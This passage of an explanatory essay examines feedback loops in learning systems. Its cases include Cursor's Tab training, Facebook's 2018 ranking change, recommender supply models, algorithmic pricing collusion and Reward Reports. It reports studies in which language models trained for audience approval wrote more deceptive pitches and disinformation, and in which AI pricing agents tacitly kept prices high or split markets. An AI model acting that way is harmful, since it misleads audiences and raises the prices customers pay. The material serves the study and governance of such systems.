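Cursor tells customers in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* that it may use their code, prompts and editor actions to train its models when Privacy Mode is off, but that it does not train on their data when the mode is on. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, while individuals can turn it on in the settings. New users also choose when they create an account, but Martisiute (2026), in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, reports allowing training by accident.

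This tells users that their data may be used, and some will have made an informed choice. It doesn't establish that they knew their reactions could alter the model within hours, or that they were receiving experimental versions of it. Customers can use Privacy Mode to withhold their training data, but they may still receive experimental versions trained on other people's. If most teams keep the default, the rewards will come disproportionately from individuals, whose habits may not suit a large company's code. Pagan and colleagues might call this a sampling problem.

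It has also become less clear where the data goes. Slack's *Cursor*, an entry on the app's data practices, states that data from users with Privacy Mode off will never be used for third-party training. Cursor then trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data, and on 14 August Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Whether training a joint model counts as third-party training depends on the terms. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, found that in July Cursor had removed a promise not to share certain data from accounts created before 15 October 2025 with model providers. In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported an internal inquiry, which does not prove that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

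### Similar systems

Other coding assistants now learn from experience, though few developers have disclosed an update cycle this short. GitHub says it uses reinforcement learning and continuous updates for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which closely resemble Tab, but it describes several major releases rather than new versions every few hours. The August 2026 survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* also includes agents whose weights stay fixed but which retain new tools or other components from earlier work. To count as self-evolving, an agent must perform better than its earlier version under comparable conditions. Cursor's live test made this kind of comparison for the three things it measured.

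RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers an open-source imitation of Tab's training loop, which outside researchers could study without Cursor's help. The imitation records a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press the Tab key within ten seconds. A suggestion that a programmer reads for eleven seconds and then accepts is therefore counted as rejected, so training would favour code that people accept at a glance.

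## Publishers and parties that adapted to Facebook's ranking

Unlike Cursor's users, people who post on Facebook compete for a place in other people's feeds, so they have a reason to change what they post when the company changes what its ranking rewards. In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt the ranking of its News Feed, the page where users spent most of their time, around what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Much of the evidence about what followed comes from internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

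### What the points rewarded

Facebook scored the interactions that a post prompted. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Before any multipliers, a significant comment was worth 30 likes. The scheme, as reported, does not distinguish condolences from insults. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with one another about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 likes.

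Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the feed would show more from friends and family and less from "businesses, brands, and media", as the Columbia Journalism Review recounts. He said this would improve users' wellbeing, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

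The company's less public motive was a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Metz, writing for CNN Business, reports that Facebook quickly drew up the plan for the new metric that December. The two motives could support each other. In an internal training video, an employee said people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But many users told Facebook's data scientists in repeated surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse.

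### How suppliers responded

In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the ranking favoured divisive posts, junk science and disturbing news. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists raised his complaint in a memo, and company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

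The most specific evidence comes from an internal Facebook report from April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and said it did this because of the ranking change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks but ultimately "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards ones that did better on Facebook.

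This is exogenous feedback, because the supply of posts changed in response to the ranking. Even if the supply had not changed, the same points would have had a simpler effect on what readers saw. Suppose a party publishes 100 posts, half of them negative, and the new ranking shows each negative post to four times as many people as each positive one. Then 80% of what readers see from the party is negative, although its staff write the same posts as before. The Polish estimate matters because it describes what the party posted, whereas a study of what appeared in readers' feeds could not separate the two effects.

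The case also shows that a loop can be exogenous for one organisation and behavioural for another. The party's new tone was exogenous for Facebook because it came from outside what Facebook's engineers had specified. The loop was behavioural for the party, whose social media team tried posts, saw which ones spread and wrote more of those.

### How much the ranking caused

The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, cited in a company report and then in a newspaper. A party that has become more hostile may also have a motive to blame Facebook for the change.

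Politics was changing at the same time. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in the autumn of 2017. The rise therefore began before the ranking change, during a crisis that would have produced many insults anyway. Donald Trump's digital strategist, Brad Parscale, said that political videos had begun to do worse on Facebook by mid-2017, also before the ranking change. Mother Jones (2020) describes MSI as one of several tools that Zuckerberg's engineers designed in late 2017, and another change from that time favoured news sources based on user surveys. A publisher whose traffic fell in 2018 couldn't easily tell which change was responsible.

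A better test would compare a party's Facebook posts with what it publishes elsewhere. If the negative share rose from 50% to 80% in its posts and from 50% to 70% in its press releases, a general rise in political negativity could explain 20 of the 30 percentage points. The remaining 10 would be a rough estimate of Facebook's effect, and perhaps too low, since a party that learns to attack on Facebook may also start writing more negative press releases. The feed experiments on Facebook and X can't measure this effect because they left publishers' incentives unchanged.

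Facebook's public answer was that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman said in a statement also quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is surely right, but the company's memos made a narrower claim, that the ranking had unhealthy side effects on political and news content. The evidence for that claim is fairly good, because several kinds of content supplier in several countries independently described the same incentive, and the point system did contain it.

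### Engineers as the learning algorithm

Facebook, like its rivals, relied on supervised learning. According to Gilbert and colleagues, platforms don't use reinforcement learning for the whole task because there are too many items to choose from, human behaviour is poorly understood, and a firm can retrain a large model at most daily. Many firms instead combine predictions from occasionally updated models with a hand-written rule, and the MSI points look like such a rule.

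Gilbert and colleagues don't apply their label "human-driven RL" to Facebook's 2018 ranking change, but it fits that change as well as it fits PredPol, because people carried out each step that an algorithm would otherwise have performed. Facebook's staff saw comments falling, changed the ranking, measured comments and daily users in tests, and then argued about what to change next.

A major advantage of the human version of the loop was that Facebook's staff read Peretti's email, the user surveys and the interviews with Polish parties, which an agent rewarded with MSI points could not have used. By April 2019 a data scientist had proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Colleagues later focused on a part of the ranking that boosted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share it or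 comment on it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

Extending it proved harder. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, wrote in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Staff had evidence that the metric was causing harm, but Zuckerberg wanted to judge the remedy by that same metric. Facebook's managers could have questioned the objective, since they had replaced the previous one only two years earlier, but on this occasion they treated MSI as fixed, much as a learning algorithm treats its reward.

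Publishers took less than a year to notice what Facebook's new ranking rewarded. In August 2021, nearly three years after Peretti's email, the company said it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

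### Producers who compete for a recommender

Performative prediction treats a population's response to a model as given. Other theorists have tried to derive the response from what suppliers stand to gain. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, describe each user's tastes and each item's content as lists of numbers, such as how much news and how much comedy. An item's value to a user is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. The recommender knows everybody's tastes and shows each user the item they value most. Each producer makes one item $p$, earns 1 for every user who is shown it, and pays a cost of

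$$c(p) = \lVert p \rVert^{\beta}$$

where $\lVert p \rVert$ is the item's overall quality and $\beta$ sets how steeply the cost rises with quality.

Suppose one user wants only news and another wants only comedy. An item worth 1 to one user and nothing to the other costs 1 to make, whatever $\beta$ is. If quality is measured as Euclidean length, an item worth 1 to both users has a quality of $\sqrt{2}$ and costs $2^{\beta/2}$. When $\beta = 2$, the combined item costs 2, the same as two separate items. When $\beta = 4$, it costs 4, so specialising is cheaper.

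Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the threshold for two such users is exactly $\beta = 2$. Below it, all producers can make the same genre in equilibrium, and above it, they must spread across genres. The threshold rises as the users' tastes become more alike, because one item can then please both cheaply, but it doesn't depend on the number of producers. Specialisation also reduces competition within each genre, so producers can make a profit, whereas competition in a single genre drives their profits to zero.

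The model assumes that all producers have the same costs and that the recommender measures value perfectly. In this model, any improvement that wins a user is also good for that user. The model can therefore explain why personalised ranking might encourage niche publishers, but not why a publisher would feel pressure to make something bad.

### Tricks and quality together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, drop that assumption. Their creators choose how much to invest in quality, $q$, and how much to use tricks, $g$, such as sensational headlines or offensive language. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks. In the paper's simplest example, a post's engagement $M$, its value to the user $u$ and its cost to the creator $c$ are

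$$M = q + g, \qquad u = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha, \qquad c = q + \gamma g$$

where $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, $\alpha$ is the value of a post made with no effort, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes tricks cheaper than quality. The platform shows the most engaging post among those worth at least zero to the user, who would otherwise go elsewhere. A creator earns 1 for being shown.

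Take $t = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, and give two creators a budget of 0.65 each.

| Creator | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends everything on quality | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Mixes quality and tricks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The platform shows the second post, which is worth nothing to the user. If it chose posts at random, no creator would gain by putting in effort, and the user would get a post made without effort, worth 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in some settings, engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendations once creators have adapted to it.

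The second creator invested in quality only because so many tricks would otherwise have driven the user away. This leads to the paper's main result, that quality and tricks rise together. Making tricks harder to produce can therefore lower the average quality that users consume, because creators use fewer tricks and need less quality to compensate. A platform that ranked by quality could even get more engagement than one that ranked by engagement, though real platforms can't observe quality directly.

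To check the main result, the paper uses a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated how angry the author of each tweet seemed. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier got slightly more favourites, with a rank correlation of 0.131 in the personalised feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. Immorlica and colleagues use favourites as a measure of quality, which is doubtful because anger itself may attract favourites. The correlation would then appear even if the angry tweets were no better than the others.

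A platform could include suppliers in its specification. Gilbert and colleagues mention research that lengthens a recommender's horizon to account for what keeps both creators and users on the platform. But a party whose attacks were spreading well would presumably stay, so rewarding the recommender for keeping creators would not have discouraged the shift in Poland.

### People who learn from likes

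Both models describe suppliers who have already settled on their best strategy, but real suppliers have to find it by trial and error. William Brady and colleagues studied this process in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), using 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. People who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage went on to express more of it, though doubling the feedback predicted only about 2–3% more outrage the next day. Two experiments with 240 participants in total also found that positive feedback increased later outrage, which makes it more plausible that feedback caused the increase on Twitter. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, people responded less to feedback and seemed to follow the local norm instead.

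A 2–3% change is much smaller than the Polish party's 30 points, but a party's staff read the statistics for every post and choose their tone deliberately, while most Twitter users aren't campaigning. The study also didn't vary Twitter's ranking, so it shows that people learn from an audience's reactions, but not how much a platform's ranking weights affect what they learn.

### Language models that compete for an audience

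A publisher can now automate this learning. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each real product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

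The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against the untrained version. The last two columns show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product in one task and as disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
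| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract reports relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute changes. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing, shown in the second row, is an increase from about 23 flagged pitches to 27 out of 1,024. The 188.6% rise in disinformation, in the fifth row, is harder to dismiss, since it is an increase from about 17 posts to 49. In one of those posts, the trained model changed a death toll of at least 78 to 80. The abstract also pairs some gains and harms from different training methods or different models. For example, the 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation beside it came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points with that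 method.

Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training, so competition for an audience doesn't always produce falsehood. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, populist language and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

If these gains carried over to a real market, they would disappear once every seller trained its model. A seller using the trained Llama model wins about 56% of customers against an untrained rival. If the rival trains its model the same way, each is back to 50%, but both publish slightly more misleading pitches than before. Either seller would then lose customers if it alone went back to the untrained model.

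El and Zou tested one of their simulated results on real people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated figure. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. One trained model had described a watch case as silicone, although the product information never mentioned the material. A customer who bought the watch case and found that it wasn't silicone could return it and leave a bad review, but the simulated audience gave the models no such feedback.

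## Pricing algorithms at petrol stations

El and Zou tested each trained model against a rival that wasn't learning, but in a real market the rival's software may be learning too. Two petrol stations on the same road might each use a program that sets prices and learns from the station's profits. For each program, the other station's price is part of the environment. If one program learns to match price cuts within minutes, a cut that raised the other station's profits last month may lose money this month. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the dynamics stay fixed, but here they change whenever the rival's policy does. As with Facebook and the Polish party, behavioural feedback for one side is exogenous feedback for the other.

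Economists worry that two such programs could settle on high prices without anyone arranging it. Drivers would pay more, while both stations' profits would make the software look as if it were working well.

### When undercutting pays

Suppose each station can charge a high price or a low one. If both price high, each earns 15 a day. If both price low, each earns 10. A station that undercuts its rival earns 20 for one day, after which both charge low prices for good. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, keeping the high price pays when

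$$\frac{15}{1-\gamma} \ \ge\ 20 + \frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ gives $15 \ge 20 - 10\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must be at least 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.95$, keeping the high price is worth 300 and undercutting is worth 210. A program that looks only one step ahead has $\gamma = 0$ and undercuts, because 20 is more than 15.

The low prices don't have to last forever. If both stations return to the high price after two low days, keeping the high price is still at least as profitable as undercutting when $\gamma + \gamma^2 \ge 1$, or $\gamma$ is at least about 0.62. But the rival does have to respond to undercutting. If it kept its price high regardless, undercutting would earn 20 every day, a discounted total of 400 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

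Many economists use the word *collusion* only for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding one another for keeping prices high and punishing anyone who cuts them. The collusion is *tacit* when sellers do this without communicating. High prices don't count as collusion if they're high because a seller hasn't noticed that a cut would raise its profits, though customers pay just as much.

### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

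Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn to collude in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did in their simulated recommender. The program keeps its value estimates in a table and, after taking action $a$ in state $s$, updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

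Here $r$ is the profit the program has just earned, $s'$ is the new state and $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose the entry for the high price is 290, today's profit is 15 and the best entry for tomorrow is 300. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the new entry is $0.85 \times 290 + 0.15 \times (15 + 285) = 291.5$. The program usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random.

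In the simulation, two sellers offered similar products and chose simultaneously from 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. Each seller's program observed both prices from the previous period and its own profit. It had no information about demand, no instruction to cooperate and no way to send a message. At first it chose prices at random, then experimented less and less. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of many combinations of settings and ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

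They measured success by the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. Across the settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the example above, where each station earns 10 under competition and 15 under joint high prices, a gain of 85% would mean a profit of 14.25.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its learned strategy. The other program cut its price in the next period. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the seller that made it, typically by 3–4%.

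The horizon affected profits much as the theory predicts. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from about 85% to 16%, and part of that 16% may come from rounding to the 15 available prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't respond to a price cut, also made only modest gains.

By the end of a session, the programs had almost stopped experimenting, so their response to a price cut was control feedback. The strategies that produced this response had come from behavioural feedback during training.

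### What happened at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect among real sellers. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany requires stations to report every price change to a public database within a minute, which lets rivals see each other's prices and gives researchers detailed records.

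The records don't show which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, explain the method in a 2023 summary with the same title. The researchers measured how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

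Stations that buy new software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, assuming that a head office's decision doesn't depend on one manager's skill. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by roughly 15%.

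Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations without them. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and the increase was then almost 40%. A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, which found a similar increase in two-station markets, put the rise in the pump price at 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

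According to the draft, margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations had also become more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the idea that the algorithms gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

A faster response to competitors was one of the signs used to identify adoption, so part of the evidence on matching follows from the method. That doesn't explain why stations followed cuts but not rises, or why margins changed so late. The delay also counts against the simpler explanation that the software came with a fixed price-matching rule. When Shell promised in 2015 to match the lowest nearby price for loyalty-card holders, average petrol prices rose very quickly, according to research that the draft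 cites. But the year's delay could also mean that managers took time to trust the software and stop overriding it.

Nobody outside the companies can say whether the programs used reinforcement learning, because neither the stations nor their suppliers publish the software. Clark and Ershov write that many such programs will use reinforcement learning techniques, but the 2021 draft is more cautious. The Danish company a2i Systems, which had disclosed more than any other supplier, described a neural network that learns from past data and did not mention deliberate experimentation. a2i also told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported that its software was available there. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but only indirect evidence of how it does so.

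### Objections to the simulations

In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, Q-learning programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle on a strategy. If a period lasted five minutes, that would take eight years. The researchers reply that profits start to rise long before the strategies settle, and that firms can train their software in simulation before using it. They tested a weakness of simulation training by pairing programs from different sessions. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. With further training, the programs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Even 40,000 five-minute periods take less than five months, so a real market could allow enough time for this relearning.

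A deeper objection is that the high prices may come from poor exploration rather than an effective threat. Suppose a program tried undercutting mainly in the early stages, when its rival was still pricing at random, and estimated its value at 250. The rival has since settled on a high price that it would keep even if undercut, so undercutting is now worth 400. The program values the high price at 300 and has stopped experimenting, so, like the police department that never patrols South, it doesn't collect the data that would correct its estimate.

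Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same simulated market, then switched learning off. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a forced cut led to the same fall and recovery. But several further tests suggest that the fall was not an effective punishment:

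- When the researchers forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Work by Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern.
- In 914 pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. A recovery after a price cut therefore says little about the cut.
- The forced one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best possible plan against the rival's fixed strategy, which might involve several cuts in a row, earned 17.5% more on average than keeping to the settled prices.
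- Against a scripted rival that priced high until undercut and low for ever after, as in the two-station example, 77% of the trained sellers undercut within four periods and triggered permanent low prices.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. The researchers found this hard to explain as a mechanical return to the old price. They also found that in about half the sessions neither seller could gain against the other's strategy by changing a single choice along the settled path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute this, but their calculation allows a seller to leave the path and stay off it. When they retrained five pairs until the strategies were stable, as in the original study, the average gain from the best plan fell but was still 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to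 settle the matter.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can end up with high prices supported by punishment under some conditions, and with high prices but no punishment under others.

The results are also sensitive to the settings, as Calvano and colleagues' own variations show:

| Simulated market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, 15 prices | 85% |
| Two sellers, 100 prices | 70% |
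| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |

Even the least favourable of these markets stayed well above the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a steeper decline when they kept training time fixed and gave the programs more prices to choose from. With 15 prices, sellers ended up 64% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but with 200, only 23%. More prices create more combinations, so the programs try each one less often.

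Prices also depend on what a program learns from each sale. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a study by Asker and colleagues in which short-sighted sellers also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, and prices fell to the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learning sellers that explore enough don't collude, and that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations therefore show that independent learners can arrive at high prices, but not how often commercial software does so.

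### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without any training in the market, so the objection about training time does not apply. Its context can include past prices and profits, so it can respond to a rival through control feedback alone. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues that closely follows Calvano's market but uses language models as the sellers. Fish and colleagues examined whether the models reasoned about the risk of a price war and whether their responses to rivals' past prices would punish a price cut.

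Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several goods. The models, which aimed for profit and kept a memory of earlier rounds, came to specialise in different goods without exchanging messages. If one firm sells only petrol and the other only diesel, each has a monopoly and neither needs to respond to the other's prices. *Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso (2026) on shopping platforms, where the platform and the sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of language models shopping for customers.

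*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that studies in this field usually pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other. Real firms choose different models, write their own private instructions, and have different information about the market. Identical models also make the results harder to interpret. Two copies given the same instructions may choose the same high price because they are copies, even if neither would respond to a price cut by the other. Researchers could check this by forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, and by replacing one copy with a different model.

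### Shared software and the law

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms. The largest recent American case over pricing software concerned rents, and the conduct at issue was closer to an agreement than to two programs learning separately. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Department of Justice and several states accused it of using confidential data from competing landlords to push rents up. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

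Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. A landlord working alone would see only competitors' advertised rents. The software company can draw on private data from all its customers, so the environment its shared software observes includes some of what would be exogenous feedback for each landlord alone.

In May 2026, a federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The company must stop using other landlords' confidential information to help a landlord set rents, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina's own case continued. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, had earlier paid $7 million to settle with several states and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents.

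Renters also brought a class action against RealPage and dozens of landlords. Monterose (2026), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, reported in October that a judge had approved settlements worth about $360 million. They cover people who rented from landlords licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants denied the allegations, and the court had not decided who was right when the renters' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced the terms in July. The settlements therefore don't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, quotes a legal expert who called the approval "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

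Some states have passed laws specifically on shared pricing software. A 2025 New York law restricts landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that pools data from several landlords. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits them from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices.

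Such rules would do little about two petrol stations that bought different programs and let them learn from publicly posted prices. The stations have not exchanged private information or agreed on prices, and each told its software only to maximise its own profit. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software independently would not break competition law in most jurisdictions. Authorities look for communication between competitors because they can't observe how a manager decides on prices, and because high prices alone don't prove collusion. A station may charge more because it has higher costs or no competitor nearby.

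Investigators can also examine the pricing software itself. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market. Clark and Ershov propose testing programs before firms use them and flagging any that punish a rival's price cut. They also recommend a census of petrol stations' software to find out whether competitors tend to use the same program.

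The 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggests that such a test could mislead, because a response that looks like punishment may not deter the most profitable price cuts. They also found that when they paired sellers that had trained separately, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. A regulator that tested one station's program against a standard rival might therefore see nearly competitive prices and miss the harm. To reproduce the high prices, it would need the programs of all the competing stations, including what each had learned from the others.

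## Reward Reports and the law on systems that keep learning

A regulator who tests a station's pricing program in March may find a different program setting the prices by June. Documents about AI systems go out of date in the same way. Developers commonly publish a model card, which gives a trained model's recommended uses, scores on the main measures and known ethical problems. Some also publish a datasheet, which explains why and how they collected a dataset. Each describes the model or data only as it was when the document was written.

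Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new model card with each version wouldn't be enough. Successive updates can undo earlier efforts to limit a harm. Model cards also don't record why the developers chose a learning system, what they expected of it, or what evidence would have changed their minds. And many customers use a model through an interface that stays the same when the developer replaces the model behind it.

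The trouble at Facebook in 2018 came from making one significant comment worth 30 likes. This was a decision about how to use predictions, so a card for the model that predicted comments could have been accurate without mentioning that decision.

### The six parts of a Reward Report

The proposed alternative is a Reward Report, which designers start before release and keep updating. It has six parts:

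1. System details: who runs the system, how to contact them, and the dates between which this reward is in use.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal, the horizon, the measures inside and outside the reward, and any reward hacking already known in the field.
3. Institutional interface: whose job the system takes over, who else has a stake in it, and how people can contest its decisions.
4. Implementation: how the designers built and measured the reward, how often they retrain, and which effects they left outside the specification.
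5. Evaluation: the tests before release, and how far their results apply to live use.
6. System maintenance: how often to revisit the report, which events should prompt an earlier review, and a changelog.

The measures outside the reward, called oversight metrics, are easiest to understand from an example. Gilbert and colleagues sketch a hypothetical deployment near Oakland in which a central controller advises automated cars on lanes, acceleration and braking to prevent stop-and-go waves at a freeway exit. Its reward at time $t$ is

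$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha \sum_i \max\,[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\ 0]$$

where $v(t)$ is the overall speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and $h_i(t)$ is the gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the vehicle in front. The last term penalises gaps shorter than $h_{\max}$, which is one second, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and ten automated cars follow at half a second, the reward is $25 - 5 - 0.5 = 19.5$. Ten cars tailgating cost the controller only as much as slowing the traffic by half a metre per second.

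The designers in this example also track measures that the controller isn't rewarded for, including the longest time any vehicle spends on the controlled stretch of road. Suppose 99 cars cover its 800 metres in 32 seconds each, and one waits ten minutes to merge. The average is under 38 seconds, which looks fine, but the maximum shows that one driver was stranded. Leaving a measure out of the reward also helps keep it reliable, because the agent isn't trained to optimise it. This protection weakens if engineers start using the measure to choose between versions of the controller.

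Designers use the template to name update triggers in advance, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to require one. In the freeway example, the controller's reward was lower after release than in simulation, which prompted a technical review. The designers found that their 500-metre simulated road was too short for traffic waves to form, and they lengthened it to 800 metres after consulting California's transport agency. The changelog records the change and the reason for it, so later readers can compare what the designers expected with what happened.

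### The report on BlenderBot 3

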